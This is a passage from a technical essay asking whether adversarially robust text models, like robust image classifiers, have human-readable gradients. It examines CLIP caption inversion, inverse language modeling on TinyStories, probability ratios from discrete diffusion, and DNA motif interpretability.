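c(x) = [ (p(x₁) − p(x)) / p(x), …, (p(xₖ) − p(x)) / p(x) ]

Each entry of the concrete score is the ratio p(xᵢ)/p(x) minus 1, where xᵢ is a neighbour of x. If "The film was dull." is half as probable as "The film was good.", the entry for that swap is −0.5. For continuous data, the neighbours can be the points reached by raising a single coordinate by δ. Dividing the concrete score by δ and letting δ shrink to zero then gives the ordinary score. This limit can't be taken for tokens because they are discrete, but the ratio is still well defined.

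Meng and colleagues prove that the concrete score determines the whole distribution as long as chains of neighbours connect all the inputs. For sentences of equal length, one can get from any sentence to any other by replacing one token at a time, and multiplying the ratios along the way gives the relative probability of the two ends. (This requires every sentence on the way to have some probability, however small.)

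Gradients taken at real tokens do not have this property. In *Principled Gradient-based Markov Chain Monte Carlo for Text Generation*, Du, Amini and colleagues (2023) point out that these gradients don't determine even the relative probabilities of sentences, because they don't show what happens between one token's embedding and another's. The paper also examines a sampler that takes a noisy gradient step and projects to the nearest token. In a toy language with two tokens, the sampler came close to the right distribution for some step sizes but did not match it exactly for any.

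The ratio is also fairly easy to estimate. Two sentences that differ in one token share all their other tokens, so

p("The film was dull.") / p("The film was good.") = p(dull | "The film was ___.") / p(good | "The film was ___.")

A model that fills in blanks can supply both numbers on the right. Lou, Meng and Ermon (2023), in *Discrete Diffusion Modeling by Estimating the Ratios of the Data Distribution*, trained language models that estimate the ratios for all one-token changes at once. Meng and colleagues had earlier used a squared-error loss on synthetic, tabular and image data, but it doesn't penalise negative estimates enough, even though these ratios can't be negative. Lou and colleagues replaced it with a loss called score entropy, and their models were competitive with GPT-2 at similar sizes. *Efficient Sampling with Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this loss as the standard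 one for such models. Lou and colleagues estimate ratios for text with some tokens masked or replaced at random, and these approach the ratios for ordinary text only as the noise goes to zero.

Much larger models of the same family now exist. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) lists LLaDA, which has up to 100 billion parameters and learns to fill in masked tokens, and Google's Gemma Diffusion, which has 26 billion and learns to correct randomly replaced tokens. A lack of good language models is therefore no longer an obstacle to using these ratios.

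### What a swap should do to a classifier

Let x be a review, and let x′ be the same review with one token replaced. Bayes' rule gives the odds that x is negative:

p(neg | x) / p(pos | x) = [p(x | neg) / p(x | pos)] × [p(neg) / p(pos)]

The same equation holds for x′. Dividing the second by the first removes the last factor, which is the same for both reviews, and taking logarithms gives

change in log-odds = log [p(x′ | neg) / p(x | neg)] − log [p(x′ | pos) / p(x | pos)]

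The left side of the equation describes a classifier, and the right side contains only two ratios between neighbouring sentences, one among negative reviews and one among positive reviews. An ideal classifier satisfies the equation for every swap.

Suppose the review is "The film was good." and the classifier gives it a 0.10 probability of being negative, which is odds of 1:9. The table shows three replacements for "good", with invented ratios:

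| Replacement | Ratio among negative reviews | Ratio among positive reviews | Odds of "negative" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 4 | 0.1 | 40 |
| French | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 |
| lugubrious | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 40 |

Replacing "good" with "dull" multiplies the odds of "negative" by 4/0.1 = 40, from 1:9 to 40:9, so its probability rises from 0.10 to 40/49, or about 0.82. "French" is much rarer than "good" in this position, but by the same factor in both kinds of review, so its rarity cancels from the likelihood ratio. The background of a photograph cancels from the ideal image classifier's gradient in the same way.

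The ratio across all reviews would be a poor guide here because it averages the two class ratios, weighted by the class probabilities of the original sentence. For "dull" it is 0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.49, which shows that the sentence becomes about half as probable overall but not that it becomes far more negative. A text version of the image comparison should therefore use a separate ratio for each class.

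### A test that nobody seems to have run

The natural prediction is that a robust text classifier's swap effects match a good language model's class-conditional ratios more closely than an ordinary classifier's do. To test this, one could fine-tune one copy of a language model on negative reviews and another on positive reviews. For many swaps in new reviews, one would then compare the right side of the equation, computed from the two language models, with the left side, computed from each classifier. Using log-odds cancels any function added to both logits.

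The comparison would need some care:

- A more accurate classifier should match the ratios better whether or not it is robust, so the classifiers should be about equally accurate on ordinary reviews.
- Robust classifiers may be less confident, which shrinks all their swap effects. Comparing the ranking of swaps would avoid this.
- The classifiers should cover a range of robustness, since the similarity in images peaked at an intermediate level.

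No published study seems to report such a test for text. A related paper, *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), compares classifiers that model the text of each class with classifiers that predict only the label. It cites findings that the first kind relies less on shortcuts and copes better with unfamiliar data. These findings hint at a connection between good class-conditional ratios and some kinds of robustness, but a classifier that copes well with unfamiliar data may still be vulnerable to attack.

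The ratio is a finite difference, and a model's responses to real swaps, like its responses to paraphrases, don't determine its gradient. The test should therefore have a second version that replaces each classifier's actual change in log-odds with the gradient's estimate of it, the first-order swap score. Agreement in the first version alone would show that robust classifiers respond to words much as an ideal classifier would, but only agreement in the second would make the gradient itself comparable to a robust image gradient.

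### How well a gradient estimates a ratio

Guidance, which uses a classifier to steer a generative model toward a class, provides some evidence on the second version. Nisonoff, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Guidance for Discrete State-Space Diffusion and Flow Models*, derive an exact rule for models that change one token at a time. The rule multiplies the rate of each change by p(class | x′)/p(class | x). In the film example, swapping in "dull" raises the probability of "negative" by a factor of 8.16. Multiplying this by the overall ratio of 0.49 gives 4, the ratio among negative reviews.

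Nisonoff and colleagues also tried a cheaper version that estimates the logarithm of the factor with the swap score. They compared the two in three settings:

- For small molecules written as strings of symbols, the exact rule was as good as the cheaper version or better.
- For DNA sequences of 500 letters, the two performed about equally.
- For proteins, the exact rule matched or beat every other method on seven of eight targets. The cheaper version did better on the eighth, which Nisonoff and colleagues attribute to a badly calibrated classifier.

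The gradient thus supplied most of the useful information in these settings, which is encouraging. But DNA has four letters and proteins have 20 common amino acids, far fewer than the tokens of a language model. Nisonoff and colleagues leave text to future work, and they evaluated the generated samples, not the accuracy of each estimated ratio. Guidance also requires classifiers trained on noised sequences. In images, Kaur and colleagues obtained aligned gradients from a network trained on noisy pictures, so the DNA and protein results may be weak evidence about the gradients of ordinary classifiers.

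*Simple Guidance Mechanisms for Discrete Diffusion Models* (2024) uses the same shortcut. The tutorial *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) calls the shortcut "technically invalid" in discrete spaces and notes that it lacks formal guarantees. *CtrlDiff* (2025), which applies guidance to a diffusion language model, trains its classifier on noised tokens, as Nisonoff and colleagues did.

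The estimate's maximum error depends on how quickly the gradient changes between tokens. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the error of a swap score is at most ½ · L · ‖x′ − x‖². The squared distance between two different one-hot vectors is 2, so the error is at most L. The true change in log-odds for "dull" is log 40, or about 3.7, so the estimate would still be clearly positive if L were 1, but could have the wrong sign if L were 10.

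*Oops I Took A Gradient* (Grathwohl, Swersky and colleagues, 2021) uses the same two quantities to analyse a sampler that chooses its changes with estimated ratios. Per step, this sampler is at least exp(−½ · L · D²) times as efficient as one with exact ratios, where D is the largest distance covered in one change. The bound needs a small correction under one of the paper's two measures of efficiency. For a simple physical model of interacting magnets on a grid, it guarantees 67% of the efficiency of exact ratios. The guarantee shrinks quickly as L grows, so it may be very weak for a deep text classifier.

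Robust training might help by making the gradient vary less between "good" and "dull", which would make the swap score more accurate. But adversarial training on embeddings usually stays close to each word, as in Barham and Feizi's experiments, so most of the path to "dull" would lie outside the region that the training affects.

### Probable text and meaningful text

A classifier could also match the ratios and still be hard to read. In the table, "lugubrious" has the same effect on the odds as "dull", although it makes the sentence a thousand times less probable. Ranking replacements by their effect on the odds would tend to bring up many such rare words. Their ratios are also the hardest to estimate, because such a word may occur in only a few reviews. *Minimax Optimality of Score-Entropy Discrete Diffusion* (2026) notes more generally that a very large ratio between neighbours may have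 to be estimated from very little information, which leads to large errors.

One remedy is to multiply a swap's effect on the classifier by its overall ratio, as guidance does. This would put "dull" far ahead of "lugubrious", but much of the result's readability would then come from the language model. Even a classifier with random weights would give a list of plausible words, since the language model would rule out the others. This is the problem of the third condition again, and a fair comparison would also have to report the classifier's own ranking.

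The language model's probabilities are imperfect too. Lou and colleagues note that text from conventional language models often gets worse unless one adjusts the sampling, for example by discarding unlikely tokens. This suggests that the probabilities are least reliable for unlikely words, which make up most of the possible swaps in any sentence.

A more basic difficulty is that the ratios describe the data, including its accidental patterns. A language model trained on SNLI's contradictory hypotheses should give high ratios to the trigger words that Wallace and colleagues found there, including "tv" and "naked", which few readers would connect with contradiction. A classifier that relies on those words would be consistent with those ratios.

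## Experiments on robust text models

Two recent studies trained robust text models with the image results in mind. One recovered more of a caption's words from robust text encoders than from ordinary ones. The other trained language models to identify their input tokens from gradients, and the model that best resisted attack did this poorly. Neither study shows that people would find a robust model's gradients easier to read.

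### Recovering captions from a robust encoder

The first study concerns CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and captions into vectors and give similar vectors to an image and a caption that belong together. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, started from a plain grey image and changed it until its vector was as similar as possible to that of a chosen photograph. This produced a recognisable version of the photograph when they used a robust image encoder, but noise when they used ordinary CLIP.

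Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried the same thing with captions. To make the text encoder robust, they fine-tuned it with this objective:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over S′ of ‖f₀(S) − f_θ(S′)‖² ]

Here f₀ is the original encoder, f_θ is the copy being trained, and S is a caption. S′ ranges over the versions of S that differ by one character and contain no new English word. The copy therefore learns to map a misspelt caption to the vector that the original encoder gives the correct caption. The objective uses no class labels or images.

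Trying every possible edit would take too long, so their method, LEAF, puts a space at 50 random positions in each caption, keeps the position where this moves the vector farthest from its target, and then tries 50 random characters there. Training made 30 passes over 80,000 captions. For ViT-L/14, the smallest encoder in the inversion test, accuracy at classifying news articles under a one-character attack rose from 44.7% to 60.1%. Accuracy on unaltered articles hardly changed, going from 74.4% to 73.9%.

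For the inversion test, they took 100 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and computed their vectors. For each caption, they then searched for a text with a similar vector, using the optimiser of Wen and colleagues, which takes gradients only at real tokens. Each search started from random tokens and ran for 3,000 steps.

| Encoder | Version | Similarity reached | Word recall | Token recall | BLEU |
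|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | ordinary | 0.89 | 34.4% | 38.9% | 8.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | robust | 0.95 | 46.4% | 52.0% | 12.2 |
| ViT-H/14 | ordinary | 0.86 | 33.5% | 34.1% | 8.9 |
| ViT-H/14 | robust | 0.93 | 49.0% | 50.3% | 13.7 |
| ViT-g/14 | ordinary | 0.94 | 43.7% | 48.1% | 5.6 |
| ViT-g/14 | robust | 0.96 | 54.8% | 60.6% | 12.2 |

Word recall is the share of the caption's words that appear anywhere in the result. BLEU also accounts for word order and would be 100 for a perfect match. The robust encoder did better on every measure at every size, but BLEU stayed below 14, so many of the recovered words were out of order. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that this happens because CLIP models treat a caption largely as a bag of words. If so, the jumbled order accurately reflects what the encoder represents.

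Ordinary encoders, however, also recover some of a caption's meaning. For the caption "Two women waiting at a bench next to a street", the robust ViT-g/14 gave "two women wait a street while bench outside", after some stray punctuation. The ordinary one gave "along a street bench . two women crouwaited stares". Most readers would get the gist from either. For a caption about an old Victorian bed frame in a bedroom, the robust encoder returned nearly the whole phrase, while the ordinary one returned "victorian bed" after several unrelated fragments.

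Some of the gain also comes from words that carry little meaning. In the ten randomly selected examples for ViT-H/14, about half of the words that only the robust encoder returned are like "a", "with" and "on", and the rest are more informative, such as "hotel", "appliances" and "striped". The ordinary encoder also returned a few words that the robust one missed, including "public" and "old".

### Readable gradients or an easier search

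The recall figures could mean that a robust encoder's gradients point toward meaningful words, or just that the optimisation is easier. The similarity column favours the second explanation. A caption has a similarity of exactly 1 with its own vector, so a search that ends at 0.86 has missed a better answer. The search gets closer to 1 with all three robust encoders, and a more successful search should find more of the right words.

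Ordinary image models, by contrast, tend to have scores that are easy to raise, as the panda labelled "gibbon" shows, but the changes look like noise. In images, robustness removes these meaningless high-scoring solutions, whereas in this experiment it seems at least partly to have helped the search reach good scores at all. The optimiser may be one reason for the difference, since it can't use points between tokens, the closest counterpart to image noise.

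An easier search is still evidence about gradients. The optimiser uses the gradient at one text to find a better one, so it should work better if the encoder's output changes more evenly between tokens. Training on misspellings might have had this effect, which would make swap scores more accurate and therefore more faithful. But a gradient can predict the effect of a swap well without ranking words in a way that makes sense to a reader.

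Differences in similarity may not explain the whole gain in word recall. The ordinary ViT-g/14 reached a similarity of 0.94 with a word recall of 43.7%, while the robust ViT-H/14 reached a similarity of 0.93 with a recall of 49.0%. This is weak evidence because similarity scores from different encoders may not be comparable. A better test would be to run the ordinary encoder with more steps or starting points until it matched its robust copy's similarity, and then compare recall.

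Accurate inversion doesn't require robust training. Słowikowski and Majewski recovered most of their passages exactly from GPT-2, which had no adversarial training. They had a vector for every token, whereas CLIP compresses a whole caption into one, so the recovery percentages aren't comparable. The amount of text one can recover evidently depends heavily on how much information the target contains. In *Language Model Inversion through End-to-End Differentiation*, Denamganaï and Subr (2026) also use gradient-based optimisation, but they search for prompts that would produce a desired output text, which contains less information about the input.

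It is also unclear whether the gain comes from robustness or from the extra training, since the robust encoders had 30 more passes through 80,000 captions than the ordinary ones. Repeating the training on unedited captions would not work as a control, because the encoder starts as an exact copy of the original. With S′ equal to S, the loss is already zero and training would change nothing.

Random edits make a better control. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also trained encoders with the same captions and loss, but tried only one random edit per caption instead of searching for a harmful one. Combined with a robust image encoder, this raised accuracy under attack from 44.5% to 54.4%, compared with 63.2% for the full method. Trying 2, 5, 10 or 20 edits gave accuracies from 56.9% to 60.7%. The inversion test didn't include any of these encoders. Running it on all of them would show whether word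 recall rises with robustness or jumps as soon as an encoder has seen any misspelt captions.

Of the four conditions for an analogue, this experiment comes closest to meeting the fourth, which is that robust and ordinary models differ under the same procedure. In three pairs of encoders, word recall differed by 11 to 16 percentage points. The result also depends on local sensitivity, since the gradient guides every step, although readers see the result of a long search rather than a gradient.

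The output is readable partly because the decoder can only produce tokens. Matching a particular caption is a stricter test than looking sensible, because a decoder would be unlikely to produce "hotel" and "bathroom" together unless the target vector contained that information. But this test measures how well the method recovers a known text and involves no class, whereas in the image work people recognise a class whose score the gradient raises.

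### A gradient target for sentence vectors

In *Inverse Language Modeling for Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli, Sestito and Masi (2026) propose training language models to be both robust and invertible. The longer paper, *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, starts with an experiment that closely follows the work of Ganz and colleagues, who trained image gradients to point toward each class.

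DistilBERT, a small language model, turned product reviews into vectors, and a classifier sorted these vectors into 12 classes, one for each combination of four languages and three star ratings. Only the classifier was in training, while DistilBERT stayed fixed. The loss included an alignment term:

average over classes y of [ 1 − cos(∇ₕ f_y, u_y − h) ]

Here h is the vector of the current review, f_y is the classifier's score for class y, and u_y is the vector of a randomly chosen review from that class. The term is smallest when the gradient for each class points from the current review toward an example of that class.

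The classifier with this term was more accurate than the ordinary one in all five attack settings, by 11.6 to 16.8 percentage points. In the setting where the ordinary classifier did worst, it scored 8.9%, about what guessing would give with 12 equally common classes, while the classifier with the term scored 25.7%.

A variant that used the input itself as the target for every class did worse than the ordinary classifier in all five settings. This suggests that the target's direction matters and that constraining the gradient is not enough. But a target shared by all 12 classes pushes the classifier to respond the same way for each, which would harm almost any classifier, so the comparison provides little evidence about other targets.

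The attacks changed the vector h and left the words of the review alone. This makes the experiment much more like the image experiments, because h can change by tiny amounts in any direction, and the changed vector need not belong to any sentence. The gain is evidence that the recipe of Ganz and colleagues works on vectors computed from text. However, the classifier's gradient is a direction in DistilBERT's internal space, and the researchers didn't turn it into words, so the result doesn't meet the condition that people can read the gradient. For the same reason, there is no decoder to check, and the difference found between robust and ordinary models is in accuracy rather than readability.

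### Language models that name their input from gradients

The main experiment does involve tokens. Gabrielli and his co-authors trained very small language models, with three layers and a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In each training step, the model first predicts every next token as usual, which gives a prediction loss L. The method then computes the gradient of L with respect to each input embedding and decodes it as if it were the model's final internal vector. It normalises the gradient and multiplies it by the embedding table, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of being the input token at that position. A second loss is low when the correct token gets a high probability:

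total loss = L + 2 × (loss for naming input tokens from gradients)

Training can reduce the second loss only by changing the model's gradients. The model therefore learns directly to produce gradients that identify tokens, whereas the image classifiers of Tsipras and colleagues developed readable gradients without being trained to do so.

There are three variants, which differ in the tokens the model has to name:

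- In Identity, it names every input token from the gradient at that token.
- In BERT-like, a placeholder hides some of the tokens, and the model names them from the gradients at the placeholders.
- In Inv-First, a placeholder hides only the first token, and the model names that one.

Each variant has two forms. If e is the current embedding and g is the gradient, the direction form decodes e − g, the result of one step that lowers the loss, and the value form decodes g itself.

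If the value form works, the correct token is the one whose embedding has the largest dot product with g. By the first-order swap score, inserting that token would raise the prediction loss more than inserting any other. But the correct token normally lowers the loss, because it makes the rest of the story easier to predict. So unless the normalisation reverses the sign, the value form can identify the correct token only if the gradient mispredicts that token's effect on the loss, in which case the gradient would be readable but not faithful.

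For the inversion test, the researchers hid the first part of a story and reconstructed it from the rest, working backward one token at a time. At each position, they used the gradient to choose several possible tokens, then kept the candidate texts with the lowest perplexity. They also tested robustness by using gradients to search for nonsensical prompts that make the model produce a chosen continuation.

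| Model | Tokens recovered | Correct token in the correct position | Success of the search for nonsensical prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (ordinary training) | 20.9% | 2.4% | 95.9% |
| Identity, direction | 22.5% | 2.5% | 82.8% |
| Inv-First, direction | 13.3% | 2.4% | 89.3% |
| BERT-like, direction | 0.1% | 0.1% | 85.5% |
| Identity, value | 0.7% | 0.1% | 88.1% |
| Inv-First, value | 11.3% | 1.7% | 85.0% |
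| BERT-like, value | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The second column shows how many different tokens of the hidden text appear anywhere in the reconstruction. Only one of the six trained models beat the baseline, a model whose gradients had not been trained. It did so by 1.6 percentage points, and it put the correct token in the correct position 2.5% of the time. The other five recovered fewer tokens than the baseline.

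Recovering a fifth of the tokens is also less impressive than it sounds, because children's stories with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens share many of them, such as "the", "and", "to" and the full stop. Any passage in the right style would contain some of the hidden tokens. In one test, the hidden text was about a father in a garden with a shovel and a bag of bulbs, and the visible part went on to explain how bulbs grow. The best model's reconstruction sounded vaguely like a children's story but contained nothing related to gardening. It mentioned cars and ended with a boy who "does not want to play with the towers".

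Much of this fluency may come from sources other than the gradient. In training, Identity starts from the embedding of the correct token. That token is unknown in the test, so the researchers started from a bigram model's guess, which relies only on how often one token comes before another. The direction form decodes e − g, and if g is small, the result is close to the embedding of that guess. The perplexity filter then picks the most natural-sounding combination of candidates. Even a gradient of zero might therefore produce text that reads passably like a story.

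Training may even encourage small gradients. When e is already the embedding of the correct token, decoding e by itself should usually give the right answer, because the model uses the same table for input and output. The easiest way to satisfy the second loss would then be to keep the gradient too small to change that answer. Penalizing large gradients is a known way to make a model more robust, so this could also explain why the search for nonsensical prompts succeeded somewhat less often against Identity.

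Two reconstructions from one story support the suspicion that the models contribute little. The baseline produced "It feels on his arm. He wants to play in the window", and Identity produced "he does not want to play in the window. It feels on her arm." Two separately trained models would be unlikely to produce such similar nonsense unless most of it came from the shared parts of the procedure. Running the same procedure with the gradient set to zero or replaced by a random vector would help test this, but the paper reports no such control.

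The abstract of a 2026 version of *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs* more modestly describes the aim as approximating plausible input patterns rather than reconstructing exact prompts. This description fits the results better, although a passage about cars and towers is not a very plausible introduction to an explanation of bulbs.

### Resistance to attack without recovery

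The most surprising entry in the table is the value form of BERT-like. The search for nonsensical prompts almost always worked on the baseline and almost never on this model, but inversion recovered only 2.9% of this model's hidden tokens. Its reconstructions included strings such as "could buildDven measure its neighbign". On the best model for inversion, the search still succeeded 82.8% of the time. These results would be surprising if robustness and readable gradients went together in text as they do in images.

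The researchers repeated the experiment from the start and got the same result, so the low success rate is not due to a failed training run. The model also still worked as a language model, with a perplexity of 5.79 on ordinary stories, compared with 4.83 for the baseline and 5.08 for the direction form of Identity.

But the figure may overstate the model's robustness. A gradient-guided search can fail because no suitable prompt exists or because the gradient misdirects the search. The second case, called gradient masking, makes a model look robust to gradient-based attacks but leaves it vulnerable to others. Masking is especially plausible here because the training loss acts on the gradient. The gradient at a token can take almost any value without changing how the model responds when that token is replaced with another, so training could make the gradient useless to an attacker while the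 harmful prompts still work.

The value form's reversed sign may be one cause of this. If the gradient makes the most suitable token look like the worst choice, a search that follows the gradient will tend to avoid suitable tokens. But the sign can't be the whole explanation, because the value forms of Identity and Inv-First also have reversed signs, and the search succeeded against them 88.1% and 85.0% of the time. BERT-like differs from both in hiding tokens throughout the text, though it isn't obvious why that should matter so much.

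The few searches that succeeded give a further hint of masking. The prompts they found lowered the loss for the chosen continuation by an average of 3.01 compared with the original text, against 2.31 for the baseline, so the weaknesses found in this model were on average at least as large as those in an ordinary one. But only 0.8% of searches succeeded, so this average rests on very few cases, and they are unlikely to be typical.

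The paper treats the result as a possible step toward robust models but adds that it needs "a deeper investigation". One simple test would be a search that tries random replacements and keeps the ones that work, without using gradients. Another would be to test this model on the nonsensical prompts that worked on the baseline. If either succeeded often, the apparent robustness would be mostly gradient masking, and there would be no real dissociation to explain. If both failed, the model would be robust even though its gradients don't help recover text, which would be a direct counterexample to the idea that robustness makes text gradients readable.

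Large attacks on a robust image classifier tend to produce images of the target class. By analogy, a search against a robust language model should find prompts related to the continuation. The prompts did become slightly less strange. Their perplexity, measured by a separate language model, fell from about 17,300 for the baseline to between 8,300 and 12,300 for the trained models. But ordinary story text scores about 44, and the researchers describe the prompts as still meaningless. The trained models' prompts scored between 0.11 and 0.18 for similarity of meaning to the original text, compared with 0.13 for the baseline's.

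The token-naming experiment meets only one of the four conditions, that the candidate come from local sensitivity. The reconstructions aren't readable in the relevant sense, since they don't match the story. The bigram guess and the perplexity filter could account for much of their fluency. Only one trained model recovered more tokens than the ordinary one, and the margin was too small to support a conclusion.

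### What blind readers could test

Neither study had people read anything. Abad Rocamora and colleagues counted matching words, while *Inverse Language Modeling* used matching tokens and other models' ratings of fluency and similarity. These measures can't establish readability, because a list of related words with none of the caption's exact words would score badly even if everyone understood it. There may not yet be a study in which people read token gradients from robust and ordinary text models without knowing which was which.

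The LEAF encoders would suit a test with human readers, since Abad Rocamora and colleagues have released them. CLIP can score a caption for a class such as "dog" by comparing the caption's vector with those of dog photographs. For each caption, one could list the tokens in the whole vocabulary with the highest swap scores for that class and ask readers to guess the class from the list. Some lists would come from the robust encoder, some from the ordinary one, and some from random vectors of the same length used in place of the gradients. The random lists would show how often readers guess correctly by chance, and encoders trained on random edits would help separate the effect of robustness from that of further training.

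## Whether the image question applies to text at all

A blind test would measure how well readers can guess a class from a list of words. One objection is that a correct guess wouldn't mean the same thing as it does for images, because words are readable before any model is involved. If so, the search for a text analogue is misguided, or at least misdirected.

### The argument from meaningful units

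The argument has four steps:

1. A single pixel means nothing to people. If a gradient looks like a dog, the dog must come from how the model's sensitivities are arranged.
2. A token usually means something to people on its own.
3. Any list of tokens will therefore seem to be about something, whatever vector it came from.
4. So a readable text gradient is no evidence that the model responds to what people respond to.

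The claim about pixels is correct, because a random vector displayed as an image looks like static and, for practical purposes, never like a dog. The claim about tokens is mostly correct too, and it explains why Sato and colleagues' restricted directions always led to a word.

The problem is that the last two steps use "readable" in different senses. Any list of tokens is readable in that it consists of words, but those words may not fit the class. A reader shown "Tuesday", "lamp" and "seventeen" would not guess that the gradient raises a film review's "negative" score. Suppose readers would connect 500 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, about 1%, with negative reviews. Ten tokens drawn independently and at random from the vocabulary would include at least five of these about once in 40 million lists.

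That figure is too optimistic, because the top ten tokens for a random vector are not independent. Words with similar embeddings have similar dot products with any vector, so they tend to rise in the ranking together. A random vector might return a list of months, surnames or, occasionally, insults. A coherent list is therefore weak evidence about the model. A list is good evidence if readers can identify the right class from it much more often than from lists produced by random vectors.

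So the argument applies to casual demonstrations, where readers see a few sensible words and supply the connection themselves, but not to a controlled test. It also points to a difference between images and text that a controlled test would not remove. An image gradient shows a dog only if thousands of entries fit together, whereas a text gradient can rank "dull" first if the classifier has simply learned that "dull" goes with bad reviews. An ordinary classifier learns that too, so a matching list is evidence about the model but not necessarily about anything that robust training adds.

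### Reasons that concern the training method

In *Inverse Language Modeling towards Robust and Grounded LLMs*, Gabrielli and his co-authors give other reasons for doubt. They call the standard formulation of perceptually aligned gradients "not directly transferable" to language models. Their reasons are that:

- pixel values are continuous, and a single image contains the information that identifies its class, whereas a language model's prediction depends on the whole sequence;
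- one-hot vectors carry no information about meaning;
- the gradient at one token lacks the context of the sentence, much as one pixel is not enough to determine an image's class;
- the vocabulary is so large that the training loss would take too long to compute.

The comparison with a single pixel counts against the paper's conclusion. Image gradients can be readable even though no single pixel identifies the class, because people look at all the entries together. The gradient at one token does reflect context, since it depends on the whole sentence. In most networks, the gradient at "dull" will change if "was" becomes "wasn't". A diagram in the paper shows that changing one token affects only the later internal vectors during prediction, but affects the gradient at every token.

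Neither a one-hot vector nor a pixel's brightness encodes meaning, so this does not set text apart from images. The lack of small steps between tokens is a more serious difference, for the same reasons that the geometric explanation failed.

The alignment loss that Ganz and colleagues used is hard to apply to language models because it needs one gradient per class, and every token in the vocabulary is a class. The paper's review classifier had only 12 classes, but the loss would need 2,048 gradients per prediction for the paper's small language model and 50,257 for GPT-2. This is a good reason to train language models differently. But Tsipras and colleagues found readable gradients in networks trained without an alignment loss, so the computation that loss requires has no bearing on whether robust language models have readable gradients.

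### Separating discreteness from meaning

English text differs from photographs in two ways at once, since its units are discrete and they also mean something. Other kinds of input have only one of these properties, which helps to show which of them matters:

| Input | Unit | Can a unit change slightly? | Does one unit mean much alone? | Where people would recognise the class | Does robust training make gradients more readable? |
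|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | pixel value | yes, in effect | no | shapes across many pixels | yes |
| English as words | word | no | yes | single words, or several together | unknown |
| English as subwords | word or fragment | no | sometimes | words, some built from fragments | unknown |
| English as bytes | usually one letter | no | hardly | words spelled across several bytes | unknown |
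| DNA | one of four letters | no | hardly | short patterns of letters | yes, in synthetic data |
| Image as learned tokens | code from a learned list | no | hardly | the picture decoded from the codes | apparently untested |
| English as an image | pixel value | yes, in effect | no | letter shapes that form words | apparently untested |

Subword vocabularies already weaken the claim that tokens are meaningful. A tokenizer may split "lugubrious" into several fragments, none of which means anything to a reader. Models that read bytes weaken the claim further. In such a model, turning "good" into "dull" requires changing all four bytes. If the highest-scoring letters at those four positions spelled "dull", the result would be hard to dismiss as a product of the vocabulary, because the chance of four random letters spelling a given word is only 1 in 456,976.

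There is no particular reason to expect that, though. A first-order swap score rates each change separately, so the score for "u" in the second position estimates the effect of changing "good" to "guod", which is not a word. The changes that fooled Ebrahimi and colleagues' character-level classifier, such as "mood" to "mooP", made no sense either.

### Motifs in DNA

DNA is a better test case because researchers have already trained robust and ordinary networks on it. A DNA sequence is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. One letter is almost no guide to what a stretch of DNA does, but short patterns of letters, called motifs, matter a great deal. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) explains that proteins called transcription factors regulate genes by recognising such motifs. For instance, the protein MAX binds to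 CACGTG.

Researchers train networks to predict from a DNA sequence whether a protein will bind to it. They then use gradients or related methods to score how much each letter matters, and often draw the sequence with the important letters taller. If CACGTG stands out because the letters around it are short, a biologist can recognise the motif, much as anyone can recognise a dog in a picture.

A random vector would almost never pick out the motif's six letters, because there are about 82 billion ways to choose six letters from a sequence of 200 and only one of those choices is correct. The display shows letters that are already in the sequence, so it doesn't need a decoder and avoids the main weakness of nearest-token projection.

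*Robust Neural Networks are More Interpretable for Genomics* (Koo, Qian and colleagues, 2019) reports the result closest to the image work. On synthetic sequences, deeper networks predicted better on new data but gave less interpretable scores. Three kinds of training that promote robustness made the scores significantly more interpretable, especially when the dataset was small: regularisation (penalties or restrictions that discourage overfitting), adding random noise to the data, and adversarial training.

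This result is direct evidence that discreteness alone does not rule out an analogue. The inputs are as discrete as words, the relevant patterns extend over several units, and the robust networks did better than the ordinary ones. But the study is an unpublished preprint and uses artificial data.

It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from robustness. *Towards Trustworthy Explanations with Gradient-Based Attribution Methods* (Labelson, Tripathy and Koo, 2021) compared several forms of regularisation, again on synthetic DNA. Well-tuned conventional methods produced gradients about as interpretable as those from manifold mixup, a more elaborate technique that trains a network on blends of its own internal vectors. Networks that predicted better did not necessarily have more interpretable gradients. Network design also matters. *Improving representations of genomic sequence motifs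 in convolutional networks with exponential activations* (Koo and Ploenzke, 2021) found that an exponential function in the first layer consistently made a network's internal representations of motifs more interpretable.

The image results are similar in this respect, since randomized smoothing and gradient penalties also made gradients more readable. Adversarial training may be just one of several ways to get a smoother function with cleaner gradients.

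### Noise that a better display removes

Some of the noise in DNA gradients has no effect on how the network compares letters. In *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023) studied the part of the gradient that points off the simplex, the set of permitted mixtures of letters, and removed it by subtracting the mean of the four entries at each position.

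Their synthetic data let researchers measure readability without a human judge. They used 20,000 sequences of 200 letters each. Each positive sequence contained three to five motifs from a pool of ten, which belong to five proteins. The negative sequences drew from a pool that also included 100 other motifs. Because the position of every motif is known, researchers can measure how closely a gradient matches the true motif positions. Ganz and colleagues had no such standard for photographs.

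Majdandzic and colleagues trained each network 50 times from different random starting points. The correction consistently brought the gradients closer to the true motifs. They also measured the angle between the gradient and the simplex at each position. The squared sine of this angle is the alignment ratio from the geometric explanation, so one can compare their figures with what completely random vectors in four dimensions would give:

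| Angle | Alignment ratio | Positions with a larger angle, trained networks | Positions with a larger angle, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.25 | about 20–40% | 39% |
| 45° | 0.50 | about 10–20% | 18% |
| 60° | 0.75 | about 5–15% | 6% |

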